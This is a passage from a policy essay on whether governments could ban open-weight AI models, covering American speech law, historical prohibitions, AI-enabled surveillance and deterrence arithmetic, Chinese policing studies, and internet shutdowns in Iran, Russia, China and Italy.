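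American speech law could also hinder a ban on distributing models, because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone publishes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* presents this as a serious barrier because courts have consistently treated code as speech, but past rulings are less favourable to publishers than that suggests. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but still upheld an order stopping a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the code not only expressed ideas but also let people break copy protection.

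Weights may get less First Amendment protection than source code because people can't read billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks. Vagle writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech at all. He recommends that any licensing system include speech protections anyway, so that officials can't use safety as a pretext for controlling what people publish.

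The two attempts to ban TikTok suggest that Congress would have a better chance of banning Chinese models than a president acting alone. The emergency law behind most American sanctions doesn't let the president block imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to stop President Trump from banning TikTok. Whether the exception covers model weights is unclear. But when Congress passed a TikTok law, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it, accepting the government's concern about China's access to Americans' data. The court might accept a similar argument about Chinese models, although a model running offline sends no data to China.

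Users may have stronger legal protection at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that a state couldn't punish a man merely for having obscene films in his house, though it later allowed states to punish possession of child abuse images. If courts treated weights as speech, a ban on possessing them might therefore be harder to defend than a ban on hosting them, as well as harder to enforce. This protection wouldn't help people in countries whose courts can't overrule the government.

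Private users who already have the weights and a suitable computer don't depend on any company the government can threaten. Catching them would require informants, searches or surveillance, and AI might do much of that work.

### Stopping new releases

Stopping developers from publishing new models is much easier than ending the use of old ones. The government only has to reach the few developers that can train a competitive model, and can do so while they still control the weights. Someone could leak the weights anyway, as happened with Mistral's miqu, but it would be surprising if every important model leaked.

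A ban by China could have a particularly large effect. The most recent independent ranking that the House committees reviewed put the highest American open model tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny. Beijing can order Moonshot or DeepSeek to stop publishing, which American officials can't do. The Senate's list has ten companies on it, so Beijing might need to give only about ten orders.

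Beijing doesn't seem to have decided whether to restrict open models. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and sharing, which some observers took as a promise that open releases would continue. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi then asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, and Webster thinks they haven't yet decided how to balance the two for open models. In October, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicted that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and add that some newer Chinese licences require large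 commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

Governments could have good reasons to block some releases. In September an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing most of the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost an estimated $4,400. dri.es would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that publication would make a catastrophe much easier to cause and that blocking it would substantially reduce the danger. That test is demanding for a government that accepts limits on its power, but a consolidator could cite the same dangers and ignore it.

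A government that stops new releases may not need to punish private users if it can wait for their existing models to fall far enough behind its own.

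## Whether AI surveillance could enforce a ban that earlier states could not

A consolidator that didn't want to wait would have to find the people still running banned models. Governments have often failed to stop people from making, copying or hiding forbidden things at home, which makes the third premise of the durability argument seem plausible. But those governments relied on human officials, who were expensive, slow and sometimes unwilling. If AI can do their work, past failures may be a poor guide to what a future ban could achieve.

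### Alcohol in the United States

Prohibition is the usual example of an unenforceable ban. From January 1920 to December 1933, the American Constitution banned making, transporting or selling alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. Consumption fell to about 30% of its previous level at first, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. Consumption just after repeal was almost the same, so by then the law was probably preventing very little drinking, although the Depression may also have kept people from buying more.

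Other estimates of the ban's effect are smaller. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, by about 10–20%. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. One explanation Miron offers is that illegal suppliers could evade the rules so cheaply that prices hardly rose.

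*From Prohibition to Regulation* describes how people violated Prohibition openly and on a massive scale, and identifies only one serious scholarly argument that the law succeeded. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues that the popular view of Prohibition as a failure is very far from what scholars know. Both could be right, since a law can improve public health and still leave alcohol on sale in every city. A consolidator would need a much larger and more lasting reduction than Prohibition achieved.

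Prohibition was very hard to enforce because there were so many possible suppliers. The Mob Museum's *Prohibition Agents Lacked Training, Numbers to Battle Bootleggers* counts tens of thousands of commercial stills, 12,000 miles of shoreline and potentially 22 million households that could make their own alcohol. Each of the roughly 3,000 federal agents would have had more than 7,000 households to watch. Bourbon Veach's *Wickersham Commission* (2025) reports that the authorities seized 15,370 distilleries and 1.14 million gallons of spirits in 1929, only a small part of the illegal supply. That is about 74 gallons per distillery, so many stills were probably small and easy to replace.

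Governments also didn't try very hard to enforce Prohibition. Starrett's *Dry Humor* quotes the historian Daniel Okrent, who says that only 18 states spent anything on enforcement. By 1927, the states still funding enforcement spent less than 15% as much on it as on enforcing their fishing and hunting laws. Mabel Walker Willebrandt, the federal official in charge of prosecutions, said that enforcement in New York hadn't failed, because nobody had attempted it. Prohibition is therefore good evidence about half-hearted enforcement, but much weaker evidence about enforcement by a ruler who sees the banned thing as a threat to their power.

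### File-sharing, encryption and firearms

Music companies had more information about offenders than Prohibition agents did, because people who shared songs online exposed their internet addresses. A court order led Napster, the first big file-sharing service, to shut down in July 2001, but users moved to networks with no central server. The American record industry then sued about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008. If 20 million Americans were sharing files, each had about a 0.035% chance of being sued in a given year. Most people who settled paid around $4,000, so the expected cost to each file sharer was about $1.40 a year, less than the price of two songs on iTunes.

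File-sharing declined later, when services such as Spotify offered almost the same music legally for little or no money. A consolidator could similarly offer cheap, approved AI for homework, programming and medical questions, which would leave most people little reason to risk running a banned model. Those who still ran one would mostly be people who wanted independence or privacy, and there would be far fewer of them to find.

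The United States also tried to control encryption. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) counts official efforts to block the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s as unsuccessful. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years under arms export rules but never charged him. The government relaxed most of its controls in 2000, partly because online businesses needed strong encryption.

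The controls did affect large companies, though. For several years Netscape gave foreign users a browser with deliberately weak encryption, and in 1995 a French student decrypted a message it had encrypted in eight days. Anyone who cared could get stronger encryption, but most people used what came with their software.

Tokugawa Japan (1603–1868) is the usual example of a state that reversed the spread of a weapon. Noel Perrin argued in a 1979 book that Japan almost gave up guns after using them on a huge scale in its civil wars. The government restricted gunmaking to a few towns and controlled the orders. But later historians, including David Howell, have shown that villagers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from animals. Villagers hardly ever used them against officials, even during protests.

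Perrin therefore seems to have been wrong that the guns disappeared, but the rulers got much of what they wanted. They had ended the civil wars, which removed most of the demand for military guns, and they faced no foreign invasion that would have restored it. This case is more encouraging for a consolidator than Prohibition, because the guns survived without limiting the government much.

| Ban | Demand | Ease of hiding | Suppliers | Cost of enforcement | Result |
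|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, 1920–33 | High | Easy in small amounts | Tens of thousands of stills, potentially millions of homes | More than most governments would pay | Drinking fell sharply, then recovered about half of the loss |
| Music file-sharing | Very high | Easy to copy, but users were visible online | Millions of users | Thousands of lawsuits | Continued until legal services became attractive |
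| Encryption exports | Low at first, then high | Very easy | Anyone with a copy | Low for companies, very high for individuals | The government relaxed most controls |
| Tokugawa firearms | Low after the civil wars | Hard to make secretly, easier to keep | A few gunmaking towns | Fairly low | Military use declined, but villagers kept guns |

People can copy existing AI models easily, as they can songs and encryption software. New models and chips, like guns in Tokugawa Japan, come from a few places that a government could control. A ban on using existing models is therefore the hardest kind to enforce by controlling suppliers, and a consolidator would have to rely more on catching users.

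### How detection changes deterrence

A simple rule describes how much a ban should deter someone:

expected penalty = chance of detection × punishment

Suppose the fine for running a banned model is $50,000 and users have a 0.1% chance of getting caught each year. The expected penalty is 0.001 × $50,000 = $50 a year. If AI surveillance raises the chance to 20%, the expected penalty becomes $10,000. Someone who values the model at $2,000 a year would ignore the ban in the first case and obey it in the second. Without surveillance, the government would need a fine of $10 million to get the same expected penalty, and hardly anyone could pay that.

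The difference builds up over time. After five years, someone facing a 0.1% chance of being caught each year has about a 0.5% chance of having been caught, compared with 67% for someone facing a 20% chance. The risk is higher for groups. If ten people use a shared model and each has an independent 20% chance of detection per year, the police have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of catching at least one of them within a year, and that arrest could expose the others.

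A higher detection rate also creates more work for the courts. With a million users, it would produce 200,000 cases in the first year instead of 1,000, and American federal courts handle fewer than 100,000 criminal defendants a year. But if fear of being caught made nine in ten users stop, there would be only 20,000 cases. The government could also impose fines automatically and deduct them from people's bank accounts.

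These percentages are only illustrations, and people don't calculate risks this neatly. They respond to the risk they believe they face, so a consolidator could publicise arrests to make its surveillance seem better than it was. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, which makes better detection especially valuable. Better detection would still deter committed opponents less, because they may accept a 20% risk of prison for a cause.

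### What limited earlier watchers

Watching people used to require a lot of workers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million, or one for every 180 people. It also used more than 150,000 informants, but could still watch only a small part of the population closely. Watching one person around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about 4.2 full-time jobs. At $40,000 a job, that costs about $168,000 a year.

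Bostrom describes a much cheaper system, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. AI classifies what each person is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output.

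He doesn't estimate when the cost would fall that far, or show that such a system would work. But $140 is 1,200 times less than the cost of human watchers in the example above. At that price, monitoring all 340 million Americans would cost about $48 billion a year, well under half of what state and local governments spend on police.

The cost would depend heavily on how often the AI raised an alarm. About 14,000 full-time officers could review one five-minute recording per American each year, but reviewing one per American each day would take more than five million. AI could review most of the alarms too, but people would then be less likely to notice its mistakes.

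Reading time also limited earlier surveillance. If someone speaks 16,000 words a day, a watcher who reads 250 words a minute needs over an hour to read the transcript, and can cover only seven or eight people in a working day. A language model would process roughly eight million tokens per person per year, which would cost about $8 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, not including recording and transcription. The Stasi collected far more material than it could analyse, but a consolidator with plenty of compute might be able to analyse everything it collected.

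Human officials can also refuse to cooperate. The Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) refers to corruption cases that sometimes involved the police and prosecutors of whole communities. The Mob Museum notes that Prohibition agents earned only $1,200 to $3,000 a year, which made bribes tempting. In East Germany, the decisive refusals came from people who had been loyal for years. On 9 November 1989, a Stasi officer at a Berlin Wall crossing opened the gate to a growing crowd without orders. The state knew a great deal about its citizens by then, but it couldn't rely on its own employees to stop them.

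In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that loyal AI could remove this restraint by taking over surveillance, censorship and the search for political opponents. Loyal AI would lack the personal motives that lead some human officials to take bribes or avoid arresting their neighbours. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

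They don't expect AI to be this loyal by default. Courts, journalists and legislators would press for systems that followed the law, especially in the police and armed forces. But officials might specify the rules badly, since it is hard to decide in advance whom an AI system should obey when authorities disagree about what is legal. A war or other emergency could also lead a government to use systems that nobody had properly checked.

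The argument is more convincing for surveillance than for arrests. Software alone can read messages and analyse video, but entering a flat to seize a computer still takes police officers or capable robots. A consolidator without such robots would still need some willing people, though fewer than the Stasi did. It could reduce the number further by freezing bank accounts or cutting off services instead of sending officers.

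### Evidence from China

The best quantitative evidence on AI and political control comes from Chinese police forces' use of facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest with government contracts for AI and cameras. The data included 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest, so places with more of the technology might have more protests even if it worked, and simply comparing them with places that had little would be misleading.

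The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather. They used a statistical method to find which combinations of 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and wind, best predicted unrest when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They then tested whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places whose police had already bought more AI.

An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the figures vary) in the police's stock of AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. When the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone had no clear effect. Neither did AI bought by other government departments, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and more of the recruits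 had desk jobs, which suggests that AI was replacing some of patrol officers' work.

The estimate for AI alone is rather imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's political stability depends mainly on AI. But their data end before modern language models became common, so newer systems may be more effective.

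Another study suggests that surveillance can increase the work police do. The political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. He reported in 2021 that local governments then spent more on security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public services. He argues that this happens because a government that knows who its opponents are can punish them individually and has less need to keep everyone else satisfied.

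Both studies are about political activity that other people can usually see. Cameras can record protesters' faces in the street, but someone can use a language model at home, out of view. A surveillance system that works well against protests might therefore do very little to enforce a ban on private AI use.

### One person with an offline model

Suppose someone already has a model like Muse Glimmer on an ordinary gaming computer that they never connect to the internet. They use it a couple of hours a day and tell nobody. A firm that runs 400 H100s for its staff and customers leaves far more evidence than this person does.

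| Evidence | One person at home | A firm with 400 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | One gaming card, like those that millions of people buy for games | About $10 million of specialised chips |
| Power use | Roughly 2% of the home's electricity | About 500 kilowatts, as much as 400 American homes |
| Device software | None that reports to anyone, if the computer stays offline | Network equipment and management software |
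| Informants | Perhaps a partner or friend | Technicians, accountants, suppliers and customers |
| Behaviour | Better letters, or quicker work | A service that many people use |

The home computer's electricity use is almost useless as evidence. A graphics card that draws 350 watts for two hours a day uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours, about the same as it would use running a demanding game for that long. The firm could try to disguise its chips as ordinary cloud servers, but it would still need a lot of power and cooling. AI could check its electricity bills, deliveries and accounts for inconsistencies much faster than tax inspectors could.

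Software on people's devices would probably catch many more private users. A few companies make the operating systems on most personal computers, and a government could order them to scan for banned models. In 2021, Apple announced a related plan to check photographs on users' phones for known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. Privacy advocates objected, and Apple abandoned the plan the next year. A scanner that compared checksums would miss altered copies of a model, but a better one could look for any very large file of weights, or for the pattern of calculations a language model produces.

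A scanner couldn't report an offline computer until its owner reconnected it, and computers with older or free operating systems might not have a scanner. The government would have to ban those systems too, or make approved software a condition of using the internet. Someone could still use an approved computer online and keep an old one offline to run the model.

Bostrom points out that with his tags, the authorities wouldn't need to break any encryption, because they could see everything people typed and everything on their screens. But this would require cameras wherever someone might use a computer and a way to catch people who took off their tags, and no country has such a system.

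Informants and changes in people's behaviour could reveal some AI use that other surveillance misses. AI could detect that a slow writer had suddenly become prolific, but a new editor could also explain the change, and programs meant to detect AI-generated text often flag text that people wrote themselves. If some approved models were legal, officials would also have to work out which model a person had used. Someone who only asked a model for advice might not change their behaviour enough for anyone to notice.

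The chance of catching a careful offline user is therefore probably much closer to 0.1% than 20%, unless the government has cameras in homes or informants close to the user. But most users aren't this careful. If they kept models on ordinary computers that were connected to the internet and installed every update, device scanning alone might raise the chance well above 20%. AI surveillance could therefore end most casual use while rarely catching the small number of disciplined users.

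### False alarms, exempt officials and legal limits

A detection system that rarely flags innocent households can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one million of America's 130 million households run a banned model. If the system flags 20% of them each year and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 200,000 offenders and 1.29 million innocent households. Only about 13% of the flagged households would be offenders.

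A government that respected people's rights couldn't punish them on that evidence, but a consolidator could search every flagged home. The 10,000 search teams would need four and a half years to visit every American household, compared with about 19 days to visit the 1.49 million flagged ones. The system would therefore make searches much more practical, even though it would be wrong about most of the households it flagged. Its mistakes would still hurt the consolidator politically, because police would have searched the homes of more than a million innocent families.

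Officials might also want exemptions for themselves. The Wickersham Commission had extensive evidence of drinking in homes, clubs and hotels, including at parties held by people of high standing. The bootlegger George Cassiday sold alcohol inside Congress's office buildings for much of the 1920s. Officials under a consolidator might want private models for investments, personal problems or plotting against their colleagues. If their computers were exempt, they could supply models and unmonitored hardware to others. Bostrom would have AI and people watch the officers who run his system, but whoever controlled the system could still exempt themselves.

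Public resistance is harder to predict. *Plans Which Have Been Proposed Toward More Effective Enforcement*, a chapter of the Wickersham report, quotes a Prohibition administrator who wanted 50 agents and 10 investigators for a single city and didn't expect even that to make it completely dry. The commission found the political possibilities of a federal force in every community "disquieting". A camera in every home would presumably worry people more. Bostrom expects such a system to take many years to build, plus time to win political support, so opponents would have opportunities to stop it. But he thinks people might also drift into nearly complete surveillance by accepting one convenient device after another.

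American law would impose some limits. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents used a thermal camera to detect heat from a man's house, where he was growing marijuana under powerful lamps. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search and normally required a warrant. The same reasoning would probably apply to police who used a sensor to look for a computer running AI. In 2018 an appeals court also ruled that a city was conducting a search when it collected detailed electricity readings from homes, but it allowed the programme because the city wasn't using the data to investigate crimes.

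These protections have gaps. Courts generally give less protection to records that people have shared with companies, such as receipts for computer parts. Companies can also voluntarily scan their customers' files and report what they find. And search laws bind only a government that obeys its courts.

### Whether early spread makes later enforcement more invasive

Some people who want to restrict dangerous AI argue that if governments let it spread now, they will need much more intrusive controls later. This is true of published models, because once people have copies on their own computers, enforcing a complete ban on private use requires the government to monitor what people do at home.

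But if training became cheaper, keeping models closed would only delay the problem. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today, and that better methods and chips reduce the cost by two thirds each year. It would cost about $1.2 million after four years and $5,000 after nine. Even if nobody published such a model, the government would eventually have to watch small firms and then ordinary people, unless it controlled the methods or the hardware. If such models spread early, this invasive enforcement would be needed sooner.

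How invasive the controls must be also depends on what the government wants to prevent. If one person could use a model to kill millions, the government would need to catch almost every user. A government that only wanted to consolidate control could ignore thousands of hobbyists and watch only organisations and people with a lot of chips, who are much easier to monitor. Early spread therefore makes a complete ban much more intrusive, but it may add little to the surveillance needed to reverse broad access.

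Fear of the more dangerous kind of model could still help a consolidator. Bostrom's argument for surveillance starts from the possibility that some future technology will make mass destruction easy for individuals. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* notes that he considers the truth of this hypothesis an open question. He also told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn’t exactly argue for mass surveillance". But because warning of a disaster might come only days or hours ahead, he considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He acknowledges that this could make oppression more likely. If fear of widely available AI led governments to build such a system, a later consolidator could turn it on.

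## Cutting network access with shutdowns and national firewalls

A government that can't find the people using banned AI can still cut the networks they depend on. This would keep them from reaching hosted models abroad or downloading new weights, without police having to search homes. But models already on people's own computers would keep working, so the third premise of the durability argument depends partly on how useful those models are offline.

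### How governments cut access

The narrowest method is to block one website or app. Internet providers can refuse to look up a site's name or to carry traffic to its numerical address. People can still switch to another chatbot or reach the blocked one through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere.

A government can also filter by type of traffic. Equipment at the country's border inspects the data and discards any kind that isn't allowed. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (Aryapour, 2025) reports that Iran's network forwarded only website-name lookups and ordinary web traffic. Such a filter stops BitTorrent and many VPNs, but a chatbot on an unblocked web page can still work.

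Slowing traffic hinders model downloads much more than chat. At 100 kilobits a second, the text of a 500-word answer arrives in about a quarter of a second. A 15-gigabyte model takes two weeks to download, and the 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model takes almost two years.

An approved-site list is stricter because it blocks everything the government hasn't specifically allowed. Full disconnection cuts all traffic with other countries and sometimes traffic within the country.

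| Method | Hosted model | Downloading weights | Model already on a local machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one site or app | Lost if it is the target | Still possible from other sites | Unaffected |
| Filtering by type of traffic | Often works through a web page | Possible from websites, but usually not by BitTorrent | Works, but some online tools fail |
| Approved sites only | Works only if approved | Possible only from approved sites | Works, but can't reach most of the web |
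| Full disconnection | Foreign models stop; domestic ones may work if the domestic network does | Impossible from abroad | Works with whatever its owner has stored |

These measures are common. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, the digital rights group's latest yearly count, lists a record 313 shutdowns in 52 countries, up from 304 in 2024. The Wire reports that 75 of the 2025 shutdowns continued into 2026. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists only 96 since January 2025, while Carnegie Politika (2025) puts Russia alone at about 2,000 a month. These groups evidently define a single shutdown differently, so their totals are a poor guide to how many people lost access or for how long.

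### Iran

Iran can disconnect itself quickly because nearly all its international traffic passes through a state-owned company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. Iran has also built a domestic network that can keep banks and government services running without the rest of the internet.

| Shutdown | Duration | International traffic lost | What stayed online |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Nearly 12 days | About 90% | Selected domestic services |
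| January 2026 | 17–19 days | Nearly all | Almost nothing at first |
| February–May 2026 | About 87 days | More than 99% | The domestic network, plus wider access for selected people |

The first of these shutdowns came during a war with Israel, and the government said it was trying to prevent Israeli cyberattacks. It lasted 11 days and 22 hours, according to the Internet Society. Iran's networks lost about 90% of international traffic but still announced their addresses to the rest of the world, so systems that track only those announcements detected no problem. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) adds that millions of Iranians kept partial access through tools that bypass the filters.

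On 8 January 2026, during widespread protests, Iran's internet traffic fell to almost nothing in a little over two hours. Filter.Watch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) reports that this time the government also shut down the domestic network, mobile phones, landlines and the special SIM cards that normally give some people unrestricted access. A government that feels threatened enough may therefore shut down even the network it built for its own use.

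When Iran's connections returned in late January, traffic was only a quarter of its previous level. Aceto and colleagues cite reports of a list of approved services that included Google, GitHub and ChatGPT. But OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Iran, so users there still had to get past the company's own block.

The longest shutdown began on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many websites, saw Iranian traffic fall to well under 1% of earlier levels. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) used daily scans of the internet to count Iranian computers visible from abroad. The number fell from about 935,000 before the January shutdown to between 10,000 and 11,000. Some of those were connected through foreign networks, so the gateway had never cut them off. Most of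 the computers still reachable through the gateway ran the mobile system, the state network or the gateway itself.

Factnameh's *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* reports that ordinary Iranians lost Google Search, Wikipedia and GitHub while selected people kept full access. The government later sold wider access to certain professionals and business owners under the name "Pro Internet", according to Gulf News' *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on*.

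General access began to return on 26 May. Two days later, OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reported that connectivity was at 86% of its earlier level but traffic at only 40%. Most devices could connect again, but people were using the internet much less or still could not reach much of it. By September the authorities had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions, according to Vesti.az.

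The economic cost is hard to estimate. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) explains that Factnameh, a fact-checking group, arrived at about $40 million a day by multiplying Iran's daily economic output of $1,016 million by the digital economy's 4% share. At that rate, 87 days would cost $3.5 billion, or just under 1% of a year's output. According to ThePrint, the monitoring group NetBlocks estimated a loss of more than $2.6 billion after 70 days, which is a similar daily figure.

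Factnameh's method counts the whole digital economy as lost, although some domestic services continued, and omits losses at the many ordinary shops and factories that also need the internet. The Internet Society put losses from shutdowns in all countries over 12 months at $83 million, about what Factnameh estimates Iran alone lost in two days. The Internet Society's estimate seems to predate the long shutdown, but timing can't explain such a large gap. Iran was also at war, so nobody can cleanly separate the shutdown's damage from that of the bombing.

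### Russia

Russia's internet shutdowns, which began in May 2025, have mostly affected mobile service. Officials justify them by saying that Ukrainian drones navigate using mobile phone towers. This explanation is plausible for some of the shutdowns, but the government now has less need to justify them this way. In February 2026 the lower house of parliament approved a bill letting the FSB, Russia's security service, demand mobile shutdowns. Legislators removed a clause that would have required a security threat, according to Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026).

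Mobile networks carry 50–70% of Russia's data (OSW, *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns*, 2026), so cutting them completely would still leave at least 30% of normal traffic on fixed lines. When central Moscow lost mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March, couriers stopped working and card terminals failed in cafes and shops (Zair-Bek, *Kremlin Tests Out Its ‘Nuclear Option’ for the Internet in Russia*, 2026).

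The government has tried to reduce this disruption with a list of approved services, which includes Russian social media, marketplaces, and taxi and delivery apps, according to The Record's *Moscow seeks to limit internet to state-approved websites amid ongoing outages*. In April it added a supermarket chain, a film service, an online encyclopedia and the channel of a leading propagandist, according to Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov’s channel to ‘white list’* (2026). Someone whose phone can reach only these services can't use a foreign chatbot.

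Russia's "whitelist" restrictions on mobile internet began as an emergency measure but are becoming normal. In July, only 30.5% of mobile sessions in the region around Moscow were unrestricted, according to *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026). A complete mobile shutdown would be very hard to maintain for that long in the country's richest region.

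### China

In China, government filtering and foreign companies' own rules both limit access to AI. The government's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, and companies need official approval to offer chatbots to the Chinese public. OpenAI and Google also exclude China from their services, so removing one barrier would leave the other in place. People in China lost direct access to Hugging Face in 2023, but they can download many of the same models from ModelScope.

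These barriers work imperfectly. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a program to recognise scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had edited, partly by its frequent use of words such as "delve". They estimated that scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of new papers by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in countries without legal access. More than 80% of the papers from those countries came from China. The gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public, so scientists hadn't simply switched to a legal alternative.

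Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and still found more use where ChatGPT was unavailable. They made this comparison because scientists who don't speak English natively have more need of an editor, which could have explained the higher use. The result shows that a motivated profession can get past such barriers. But scientists have unusual skills, foreign colleagues and strong reasons to publish in English, and most of the public may not bother.

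China's own AI companies also make the barriers much easier to maintain. Most people who want a capable chatbot can use an approved one, so the firewall affects which companies' AI they use more than whether they use AI at all.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In the best-studied block on an AI service, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. The company itself withdrew ChatGPT from the country until 28 April, so no firewall was needed.

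*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked more than 8,000 GitHub programmers in Italy, Austria and France before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. If output fell only in Italy, the ban was probably responsible. The main measure was whether a programmer published a release, a version of a program that others can install. Before the ban, about 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published one on a given day. The ban cut this share by about half for two working days, after which output recovered.

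People also looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale of relative interest. Over the week, use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, rose by about 9%.

The 50% fall is weak evidence, though, because it applied only to releases by programmers who belonged to an organisation, and broader measures of output showed no clear change. A year later, the two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which examined over 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been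 giving them faulty code. The clearest loss was in resolving reported bugs and other tasks, which fell by about a third.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used four months of data on 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal to study Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT. They found that losing access reduced Italian programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. The ban seems to have affected financial analysts too. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Both papers cover only the first days of the ban.

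Even a ban that people could easily avoid therefore reduced AI use. But ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, and GitHub's coding assistant stayed available. A company that now relies on AI agents for most of its programming would probably lose far more than 6.4% of its output if it lost access to all of them.

### How common workarounds are

VPNs are widespread in countries with heavy filtering. Aryapour reports that searches about them rose 707% in Iran during the June 2025 shutdown. But VPNs need some working connection, and most became useless in the first days of the January shutdown.

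Satellite links don't depend on a country's cables, but far fewer people have them. Activists estimated in January 2026 that Iran had about 50,000 terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, roughly one for every 1,800 people. The government also disrupted Starlink that month, according to *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026). These links can keep some journalists and activists in contact with the outside world, but they couldn't replace a national network.

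### What an offline model loses

A shutdown severs access to AI models hosted abroad, so people can no longer use them at all. It degrades the models on people's own computers, which they can still use but which do less for them.

During a shutdown, only people who have already downloaded a model still have one. In January, Iranians had little more than two hours between the first sharp fall in traffic and the near-total blackout. A 15-gigabyte model takes 20 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second, so that would normally be enough time, though not for the larger DeepSeek model. Even the smaller model might have been impossible to download once the connection began to fail.

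The owner of a local model also stops receiving updates, including fixes for serious faults. This hardly matters over a few weeks, but it would matter over several years.

Losing search matters sooner, because a model contains no information about events after its training, and small models lack many facts and often produce false ones. Owners can prepare for this too by saving the text of English Wikipedia, which is about 25 gigabytes when compressed and fits on a memory stick. But a saved copy won't include current information, such as where the army is today or whether a bank has reopened.

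Many AI agents also depend on online tools. A coding agent might need to download a software library from GitHub, test a program on a rented server and send it to a customer. Offline, it can write the program but can't complete those steps unless its owner already has everything it needs. Iran International cites an Iranian newspaper that complained AI had made starting a business much cheaper in other countries, while the shutdown kept Iranians from benefiting.

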